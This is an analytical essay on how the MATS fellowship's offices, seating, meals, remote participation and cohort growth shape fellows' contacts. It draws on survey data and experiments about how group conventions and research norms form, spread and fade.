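In the winter of 2023–24, MATS based its cohort of 63 at the Lighthaven campus in Berkeley, a renovated inn with six detached buildings, an outdoor event space and a large library. Although the buildings were separate, many fellows lived on campus, so they also met in the evenings and at weekends.

In a MATS survey, the median fellow rated the office as a significant portion of the program's value. Seminars, workshops, strategy discussions and connections from outside the program each got the lower rating of a small portion. This suggests that having a place to work together mattered more to fellows than most of the events held in it. However, fellows who valued the office could have been thinking of the desks, the garden or the people around them. Those thinking of the people may have counted them twice, since the survey also asked about the cohort.

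Fellows did not rate Lighthaven noticeably higher than earlier cohorts rated their more ordinary offices. MATS points out that fellows were rating the office relative to the rest of the program, which had improved, and that many had never worked in an office before. So the ratings can't show whether living on site brought the cohort closer together.

MATS had worried that combining home and office would blur the line between them. At the end, 44 of 56 fellows said their work-life balance felt appropriate, eight said they worked too much and four said they didn't work enough. Of the fellows who attended in person, 47 were happy with the mix of coziness and professionalism, eight wanted something more professional and one wanted it cozier. One fellow liked having people around but sometimes found it "a little bit much". People who would hate living with their colleagues may not have applied,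 or may not have answered, so this general approval doesn't mean that everyone would thrive in such a place.

Some mentors were less pleased. One had to meet fellows "in a public area without a table, on a couch". Another liked the venue but got less done there than at Constellation, probably because of interruptions in a public area. A third called the venue "Very comfortable and good for informal interactions; not great for work."

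These complaints are the best evidence from MATS that working close together has drawbacks, and that the drawbacks may affect different people from those who benefit. A fellow who asks a mentor a quick question saves an afternoon, but the mentor loses ten minutes and their train of thought. If ten fellows each stop by twice a day for five minutes, the mentor loses an hour and forty minutes. Senior fellows who know a popular piece of software could have the same problem. A survey of only the people who got help would make the office look better than it was.

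People can also be less frank in an open room. Someone who suspects that a month of a colleague's results come from a bug would rather not say so in front of eight people. Fellows already hide some problems from their mentors, and they may hide more in a public area. An open room could therefore lead to more conversations but less criticism. MATS didn't measure either, so it's unclear how often this happened.

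MATS had asked mentors about their needs beforehand, and said it would have found private space for those who later complained if they had raised the problem during the program. Finding space at short notice would be harder with a larger cohort. If each week 120 fellows each meet a mentor for an hour and a research manager for half an hour, they need 180 hours of private space. That would fill four and a half rooms for forty hours, and a program would need more because people want to meet at similar times. Fellows would also need somewhere to talk to each other in private.

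### Remote fellows and remote speakers

Remote fellows in the winter of 2023–24 reported smaller gains in professional contacts and potential collaborators than other fellows did. MATS took this as a sign that its networking events had helped. But remote fellows missed the office, the meals and the shared housing as well as the events, so any of these could explain the difference. Only five of the 63 fellows were remote for the whole program, too few for a reliable comparison. Whatever kept them at home, such as family duties, might also have left them less time to meet people.

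A fellow in the previous cohort offered a hypothetical comparison that isolates the effect of surroundings better than the comparison of contacts does. Without MATS, this fellow expected to have worked remotely for the same mentor, "in a much worse environment", and wasn't sure of achieving anything. The mentor and the research would have been the same, so the fellow evidently thought the surroundings made the difference.

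Distance from a mentor probably does less harm than distance from peers. Mentor meetings are already scheduled and can take place by video. One winter fellow described talking through ideas with a mentor who was in the room only "virtually" as a huge benefit. MATS also found that when a mentor was elsewhere, research managers could support fellows in person and keep the mentor informed. But peers also help through unplanned remarks, such as a comment from a neighbor who glances at a graph. A remote fellow has to decide whether a question is worth a message, and small doubts often don't seem important enough to send, even when they would have led to the most useful answer.

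Allen later found, in data from a computer manufacturer with offices in many places, that people who were farther apart also telephoned each other less, so calls did not make up for the distance. The likely explanation is that people mostly call or message those they already talk to, and it still applies even though Slack and video calls have made remote contact much easier.

According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, whether a fellow may take part remotely depends primarily on the mentor's preference. That makes sense for the research, but mentors see only part of what remote participation affects. A mentor who works well over video may lose nothing, while the fellow and the rest of the cohort lose contact with each other. MATS strongly encourages people to come in person, citing day-to-day contact with the cohort and the wider field. For winter 2027, MATS says it is open to remote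 participation for "exceptional candidates", who may be the people others in the cohort would most have liked to sit near.

In the summer of 2023, MATS hosted 11 speaker seminars in person, 11 remotely and one in a mixed format. Rocket and colleagues report that fellows rated the in-person seminars 0.9 points higher on a ten-point scale. If the format made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about once in 114 times.

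Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but Rocket and colleagues name two others. The in-person speakers were researchers who happened to live in the Bay Area, and fellows may have found them more interesting for reasons besides the format. Fellows also chose which talks to attend. Many of the speakers worked at Constellation, next door to that summer's office, so a fellow could have enjoyed a talk more because they already knew the speaker or hoped for a job there. The ratings also came from optional surveys. If the test counted each rating as separate evidence, it overstated the certainty too, because 50 opinions of one excellent speaker are little evidence about remote talks in general.

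Even if the format caused the whole gap, these were ratings of remote speakers, not of remote fellows. People in Berkeley could watch a talk from London together and argue about it afterwards, which may be the most valuable part for a cohort. A fellow watching alone would miss that discussion, however good the speaker was. To learn more about format, a program could randomly assign half the fellows to hear a visiting speaker in person and the other half to watch by video in the next room.

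### One cohort in two cities

The cohort that began on September 28, 2026 works in Berkeley and London. The Berkeley office is downtown, and MATS's *Operations Generalist (Berkeley)* (2026) offers staff catered lunches and dinners on workdays. The London office is on Central Street, in a space run by the co-working company Fora. MATS's *Office Manager (London)* (2026) makes one person responsible for meeting rooms, daily catering and changes to the furniture and layout.

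The London office's new address could change whom MATS fellows meet by chance. After the summer of 2023, 16 of the 25 extension fellows worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office shared with others in the field, and seven worked remotely. Other tenants of a commercial co-working space could be in any business. If MATS shares a kitchen with them, its fellows are unlikely to get advice on interpretability there. They would have to visit other AI safety researchers, whom they might previously have run into in a shared office.

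Most fellows have always taken part from Berkeley. There is no published figure for the split between the cities, so the table shows three possible splits of 120 fellows, again assuming that 2 percent of people share a rare interest.

| Berkeley and London | Pairs who share a city | Chance of a rare match in the same city, for a Berkeley fellow | The same chance for a London fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
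| 100 and 20 | 72 percent | 86 percent | 32 percent |
| 90 and 30 | 62 percent | 83 percent | 44 percent |
| 60 and 60 | 50 percent | 70 percent | 70 percent |

With 90 fellows in Berkeley and 30 in London, those in Berkeley hardly notice that a quarter of the cohort is elsewhere. Fellows in London are effectively in a cohort of 30, so they know their peers better but have fewer to choose from. Averages for the whole cohort would mostly describe Berkeley. A program that wants to know how growth affects its fellows should therefore report the two offices separately, and could find that almost no one experiences a cohort of 120.

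Some fellows choose London to be near their mentor. If their streammates do too, the stream stays together and loses contact only with other streams. Other fellows prefer Britain to the United States. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* also described London as a fallback for people who couldn't get an American visa. Such a fellow might be in London while the mentor and the rest of the stream are in Berkeley, which is probably the hardest position in the program. London is usually eight hours ahead, so at 6 p.m. there, the others have been at work for about an hour.

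Clancy's argument supports bringing everyone together at the start and then letting them separate. For a cohort with 90 fellows in Berkeley and 30 in London, flying the London fellows to Berkeley would be much cheaper than the reverse. But it would exclude the fellows who are in London because they have no US visa, and they are the most cut off and most need to meet their streams. Sending the Berkeley members of those few streams to London for a week would let them meet, and would cost less than moving the whole cohort.

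Some fellows work away from the cohort's office even when they are in the same city, as those in the Alignment Research Center's stream do. They lose unplanned contact with the rest of the cohort but gain it with the center's researchers, who know far more about their projects than most fellows do. That may suit someone who already knows what they want to work on, but it would be worse for someone hoping to find a co-founder.

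Extension fellows could make London feel less small. Many more of them chose London than Berkeley in 2023 and 2024. If that is still true, a newcomer there might work beside nearly as many experienced fellows as new ones, and should more easily find someone who knows how the program works. Members of the MATS residency can divide their time between offices in London, Berkeley and Washington. MATS requires them to spend at least a third of their time in person but gives them no fixed base. Someone who moves between offices is often away and so less available to colleagues in each one, but could be the only person who notices that two fellows on different continents are building the same tool.

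### Who sits next to whom

Sharing a building makes planned contact easy. Two fellows who already know they should talk can do so within minutes, everyone can attend the same lightning talks, and if the program has one dining room, they can also eat together. But a shared building guarantees very little unplanned contact beyond a fellow's own part of it. Whether fellows come across people they had no reason to look for depends on where the desks, stairs and kitchens are.

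Suppose the program in the round-room example splits its 120 fellows over four floors of 30. If people only talk to those on other floors when they plan to, the fellow in the middle has about seven regular contacts instead of eleven. The program has recreated a cohort of 30 on each floor. That might be reasonable if done on purpose, but it would be a strange result for a program that grew to give fellows more people to meet.

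Who is on each floor matters as much as how many people are. If the program gives each track its own floor, fellows who only mildly prefer their own field may end up talking almost entirely to people in it. A governance fellow would have to go to another floor to find an interpretability researcher, without knowing which one to look for.

Assigning desks involves the same choice on a smaller scale. A fellow in the middle of the room has six or seven others within 5 meters. If the program seats streams of ten together, nearly all of these neighbors will be streammates, who have a reason to talk anyway. If it assigns desks at random, the fellow has about a 40 percent chance of having at least one streammate that close. Streammates would then have to get up to ask each other things, which could slow down a team that shares code. Seating streammates in pairs, with people from other streams around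 them, is a reasonable compromise. Each fellow then sits beside a colleague who understands the work and near several people who might see it differently.

Because sitting close together seems to matter most at the beginning of a relationship, a program could also change the seating once partway through. Each fellow would then sit near about 13 people over the program. The first set of neighbors would have five weeks to get acquainted and could keep talking afterwards. Changing seats every week would introduce more people, but most would move before they understood what the person beside them was working on, and having to set up their desks again each time would annoy them.

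Meals can do more than desks to connect fellows because they bring everyone within a few meters of each other. A fellow who eats lunch and dinner at the office five days a week for ten weeks has 100 meals there. If people sat down at random in groups of six, the fellow would share a table with almost everyone in a cohort of 120 at least once. In practice people sit with their friends, so meals mostly reinforce existing ties. A random draw for one lunch a week would still put each fellow at a table with about 41 different people in ten weeks. A member of the largest cohort would have to know that many people for the cohort to be as densely connected as one of 30, though sharing one lunch is only a start to knowing someone. The draw works only if there is one dining room or if it sends people to other floors.

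The effects of common rooms are harder to predict. A single good coffee machine brings together people from the whole building, while one on every floor gives them less reason to leave their own. But a kitchen in the middle of the desks disturbs the people working around it. The obvious arrangement is to put the noisy shared space near the stairs and keep some rooms quiet. Co-working tenants may have little control over where the kitchen is, but they can usually decide who sits closest to it.

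Seating is also unusually easy to study. If a program randomly assigns the 120 desks in the round room, about 390 pairs of fellows will sit within 5 meters of each other, with no need for extra meetings. At the end, the program could ask each fellow who had commented on their research, then compare these pairs with the thousands who sat farther apart. Each fellow belongs to several pairs, so 390 pairs provide less evidence than 390 independent meetings would, and fellows would have to use their assigned desks. Even so, one cohort should be enough to show whether neighbors exchange comments twice as often as other fellows.

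## How shared norms form as groups grow

Fellows who sit together and comment on each other's drafts may come to agree on what a good draft looks like. A large cohort could fail to agree, or could agree and then lose that agreement when the next cohort arrives. Researchers can study the two problems separately in laboratory experiments. The tasks are much simpler than research, but experimenters can watch a norm form from nothing and control who meets whom.

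### Naming a face in groups of 24 to 96

*The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) reports an experiment in which groups of strangers named a face in a picture online. In each round, two partners had 20 seconds to type a name. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, but balances couldn't fall below zero. They then saw each other's answers and moved on to another partner. Players didn't know how many people were in their group and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

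The researchers varied who could meet whom. The table shows the average share of a group that used its most popular name.

| Possible partners | Group sizes | Share using the most popular name |
|---|---|---|
| The two nearest people on each side | 24 and 48 | 30 percent |
| Four people chosen at random | 24 and 48 | 33 percent |
| Anyone in the group | 24, 48 and 96 | 96 percent |

In groups of 24 to 96, who met whom affected agreement on a name far more than group size did. When any member could meet any other, groups of 24 agreed on one name within 20 to 22 rounds, and the group of 96 took about as long. Groups of 24 whose members each had only four partners never agreed.

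People with four partners did better at first, and some groups were matching half the time by the fourth round. But these groups never matched more than 75 percent of the time, because people who kept matching with their neighbors had no reason to give up a name that others didn't use. Under open mixing, early failures kept people from settling on a local name.

The group of 96 reached agreement without everyone meeting. They played 40 rounds, so with random partners each person would have met about 33 of the 95 others. A weekly random lunch draw would introduce a fellow to slightly more people over a year. However, a colleague's standards are harder to learn over one lunch than a name shown on a screen.

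A cohort divided into streams is probably more like the groups that had few partners. In trials with 12 people, the choice of network made little difference, so a stream of ten could presumably settle on its own norms quickly. One stream might treat a result from a single AI model as finished, while another expects to see the same result in three models. If fellows in the two streams rarely talk to each other, they may not notice the difference until the closing symposium.

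Local conventions might eventually merge, but fellows leave after ten or twelve weeks. In Centola and Baronchelli's model, when people meet only their nearest neighbors, the number of rounds needed for agreement grows with the square of the group's size. By that rule, a cohort of 120 would need 16 times as many rounds as a cohort of 30.

### Growing a group from two people to twelve

The names in the naming game were all equally good, but other norms can be clearly better or worse, and a group may get stuck with a bad one. For example, fellows might all benefit from showing each other unfinished results, but only if they trust everyone not to post them online, and one careless person could end that trust.

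Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, studied a game with this structure. Each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 7. A player who chooses *e* earns 20 + 20*m* − 10*e* cents, where *m* is the lowest choice in the group. Everyone earns 90 cents if all choose 7, and 30 cents if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 loses 30 cents.

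When everyone chooses 7, nobody can gain by choosing less, so the only reason not to choose 7 is doubt that the others will. If each of the other players independently chooses 7 with probability *p* and otherwise chooses 1, choosing 7 pays better than choosing 1 only when the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50 percent. With one partner, *p* must exceed 50 percent. With 11 others, it must exceed 94 percent, and with 119 others, 99.4 percent. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, the group needs only one person to volunteer.

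Earlier experiments fit this reasoning. By the fifth round, 86 percent of 37 pairs had settled on 7, but at least one person chose 1 in each of the 14 groups of eight or more.

In Weber's control condition, five groups of 12 students all played from the start. Twelve other groups began with two students. After five or six rounds, others joined, almost always one at a time, until there were 12. In nine of these groups, the newcomers had seen the lowest choice from every earlier round, and everybody knew it. In the other three, newcomers waited in a separate room and learned nothing about earlier rounds. The table compares the groups in their fourth round with 12 players.

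| How the group reached 12 | Lowest choice in each group |
|---|---|
| Started with 12 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew, and newcomers saw the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew, and newcomers did not see the history | 1, 1, 1 |

The control group that was still at 4 later also fell to 1. Slow growth with a visible history sometimes preserved a good norm, but four of the nine groups still ended up at the bottom. If each group counts as one observation, chance alone would produce an advantage over the control groups at least this large about one time in eleven, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

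Weber also describes a related experiment in which a participant acting as manager decided when to add players. All four managers added people too quickly at first, and the lowest choice fell. Two of them started again, grew their groups more slowly, and reached 12 players with lowest choices of 6 and 7. A director may likewise see the need for slow growth only after fast growth has done harm.

In one of Weber's nine groups, players came to expect the lowest choice to drop by one whenever someone joined, and several lowered their own choices in anticipation. Similarly, alumni who tell newcomers that standards slip each time the cohort grows might help cause that decline.

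MATS roughly doubled in size over three and a half years, but this differs from the slow growth Weber studied because a fellowship replaces its cohort each time, while Weber's groups kept their existing members. A cohort of 120 that arrives at once is closer to Weber's control groups, which started at full size, unless its members learn what earlier fellows did. Weber didn't test a group that started at full size after seeing another group succeed, so we don't know how much knowing that history would help such a cohort.

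Large groups may also coordinate if people can choose whom to join. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave groups and let groups merge, in a version of the game that rewarded larger groups. Small groups of players who worked hard and trusted each other formed first, and most of the doubters eventually joined them. A fellowship could similarly let two or three willing streams start sharing unfinished results, then invite others to join.

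### How long a norm lasts after its founders leave

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) studied what happens to an arbitrary norm as a group's members are replaced. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. MacNeil and Sherif (1976) describe the experiment and their own variation of it in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness of prescribed norms*.

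In the original, the researchers' collaborators posed as ordinary participants and claimed the light moved 15 or 16 inches. People in groups without collaborators estimated about 4 inches. After each series of judgments, which the researchers called a generation, a newcomer replaced one member, until all the collaborators had left. Newcomers partly adopted the exaggeration and passed some of it on for several generations. But the exaggeration faded sharply in every version, even when three of the first four members were collaborators.

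MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm was too extreme and too narrow to last. They planted wider norms in groups of four, with estimates of 9 to 15 inches in some groups and 15 to 21 inches in others. Groups without collaborators mostly settled at 4 or 5 inches. The table shows what happened to the planted norms after the last collaborator left.

| Generation without collaborators | Judgments still between 9 and 15 inches | Average estimate in those groups | Judgments still between 15 and 21 inches | Average estimate in those groups |
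|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 percent | 11.2 inches | 63 percent | 15.9 inches |
| 2 | 83 percent | 10.6 inches | 28 percent | 13.1 inches |
| 4 | 72 percent | 9.9 inches | 5 percent | 8.2 inches |
| 8 | 27 percent | 7.3 inches | 2 percent | 6.5 inches |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth of these generations had ever met a collaborator. Yet 72 percent of their judgments fell within the more moderate range, so people can pass on a norm they learned only secondhand. Each planted norm had only two groups, so the exact rates of decline are uncertain.

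Norms therefore seem to last longer when they are closer to what people would settle on by themselves. A norm that lasts can still be wrong. The light never moved, so even the groups without collaborators judged it incorrectly.

People may also drift toward easier methods. MacNeil and Sherif describe an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, published in 1971, in which three people had to choose numbers that added up to a target without talking to each other. Groups that started with an easy method kept it for all 11 generations, while those that started with a difficult one had switched to an easier one by the fourth.

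Good research habits often take extra work, such as repeating an experiment several times or writing down the expected result before seeing the actual one. A new cohort is unlikely to keep these habits just because the last one did. Fellows would need to understand why the extra work matters, or know that somebody will ask whether they did it.

### How many people it takes to change a norm

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a committed minority can replace an established norm. They recruited 194 people to play the naming game with open mixing, in ten groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had settled on a name, planted participants all began using a different one and never gave it up.

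In the five groups where planted participants made up less than a quarter of members, an average of 6 percent of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed made up 21 percent of its group. In one pair of groups, one more planted participant was enough to change the result.

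Centola and colleagues explain the sharp change with a model in which people use whichever name came up most often in their recent encounters. In this model, the tipping point is about 24 percent if people remember their last 12 encounters, and 40 percent if they remember 100, because old habits take longer to fade. It falls below 10 percent if people like the new name twice as much as the old one. The researchers caution that 25 percent is not a universal threshold, and *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) argues that much smaller minorities may be enough.

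In the model, the share of people needed to change a norm barely varies with group size, so the number needed grows with the group. A quarter is three people in a stream of ten, eight in a cohort of 30, and 30 in a cohort of 120. Three fellows who insist on reporting failed experiments might therefore change their own stream but have little effect on a large cohort. Three who habitually hide their failures would also have little effect on the cohort.

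### Judgment, mentors and research norms

Fellows can give reasons for a research norm, which the players couldn't do for a name. If one fellow shows that a popular method produces false results, colleagues may abandon it without waiting for a quarter of the cohort to object. But people with opinions of their own also have reasons to resist agreement. *Synchronising institutions and value systems* (2021) presents a model in which people who influenced each other locally did not reach a shared opinion without institutions. The paper also warns against generalizing from agreement on words to agreement on opinions.

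MacNeil and Sherif argue that people rely more on each other when the evidence is unclear. They contrast the moving light with Solomon Asch's line-matching experiments, where participants could see the right answer. Even when the rest of the group unanimously gave wrong answers, only about 37 percent of participants' judgments showed the group's influence. If the argument holds for research cohorts, fellows would probably follow their colleagues more on whether a research question is worth asking, which may take years to find out, than on whether a program runs, which they can check in a minute.

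Some office norms are much closer to the naming game. Fellows need to know whether they can interrupt someone wearing headphones, or whether a draft with gaps is ready to share. More than one answer would work, as long as people expect the same one. The experiments are a better guide to these norms than to standards of evidence.

Mentors are another source of norms, and they often return for several cohorts. In *On the evolutionary language game in structured and adaptive populations*, Danovski and Brede (2022) simulated populations developing a common language. The populations reached one faster when new members learned from parents rather than neighbors, and the best languages emerged when parents did most of the teaching and neighbors a little. The comparison with mentors is loose because mentors, unlike the simulated parents, decide who gets funding for an extension.

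In a cohort with 100 mentors, fellows who learn mainly from their own mentor could also stay divided, because they would adopt different standards from different researchers. Within each stream, fellows' wish to keep a good reputation would help maintain its standard. A program that wants one standard across the cohort would have to persuade the mentors first.

### What returning fellows can pass on

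In MacNeil and Sherif's groups, three of the four members stayed each time a newcomer arrived. A new cohort contains almost nobody from the last one, so mentors, staff, alumni and fellows in the extension phase have to pass on the earlier norms.

Extension fellows could supply a lot of it. If 75 of them shared offices with 120 newcomers, they would make up 38 percent of the fellows present. If 16 in every 36 extension fellows worked remotely, as in the spring of 2024, that share would fall to 26 percent. This is close to the tipping point in the naming game, but extension fellows don't all insist on the same thing, and newcomers don't yet have a shared habit to overturn.

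Experienced people may help newcomers form a norm without passing on the old one. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (Mohan and Biro, 2026), pairs played a game that required them to choose matching colors. When an experienced player had a new partner, the pair developed a convention faster, but it wasn't the one the experienced player had used before. Alumni might similarly help a group agree quickly on a rule about sharing drafts because they know it needs one. Having a few alumni around may not be enough to preserve a program's particular standard.

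A fellowship could also give newcomers a record of what earlier fellows did. In Weber's successful groups, newcomers had seen only one number per round, but everyone knew they had seen it. A fellowship could use its opening session to go through a real research plan, the alumni graders' comments on it, and a project that someone was right to abandon. Because the whole cohort would see this together, fellows would know what to expect of each other, which they couldn't learn from a document that some might not have read.

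The program must choose its examples carefully, because people can also learn to expect low standards from its history. Alumni could discuss the examples with small groups in the first week, before fellows settle into habits. With one alum per group of eight, a cohort of 120 would need 15 alumni. A few fellows could instead start a week early and help welcome the others, though the others might find that friendships have already formed.

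### The case for several local norms

A program may not want every stream to adopt the same standards. Suppose a research method has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious, unnoticed mistake. If all 120 fellows adopt one method, there is a 20 percent chance that the mistake affects the whole cohort. If twelve streams each choose a method independently, the chance that all the methods are flawed is practically zero, but there is a 93 percent chance that at least one is.

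The expected number of fellows using a bad method is 24 in both cases. Variety helps only if fellows notice that another stream gets different results and find out why. Streams therefore need some contact to benefit from their differences, although in the naming game more contact led to uniformity. The conflict is less severe in research because fellows can learn how another stream works without copying it, whereas players lost money whenever they disagreed.

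Streams also don't choose independently. Their members may have taken the same courses, use the same software and have mentors who trained together, so twelve streams may contain only three or four distinct approaches. A joint stream of 40 could reduce the variety further if all its mentors favor the same methods.

Local norms have drawbacks too. A fellow who moves to another project has to learn new habits, and an alumni grader may mark down a plan for failing a test that people in the plan's stream consider pointless. Differences in how streams handle confidentiality and credit for other people's ideas could do harm, so a program has good reason to set one rule for everybody on those matters. It has much less reason to standardize methods that researchers still disagree about.

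For those methods, each stream could write a short explanation of what it counts as convincing evidence, and a fellow from another stream could comment on each research plan. The halfway point would be a good time for this, since fellows would know enough to disagree usefully and still have several weeks to change their work.
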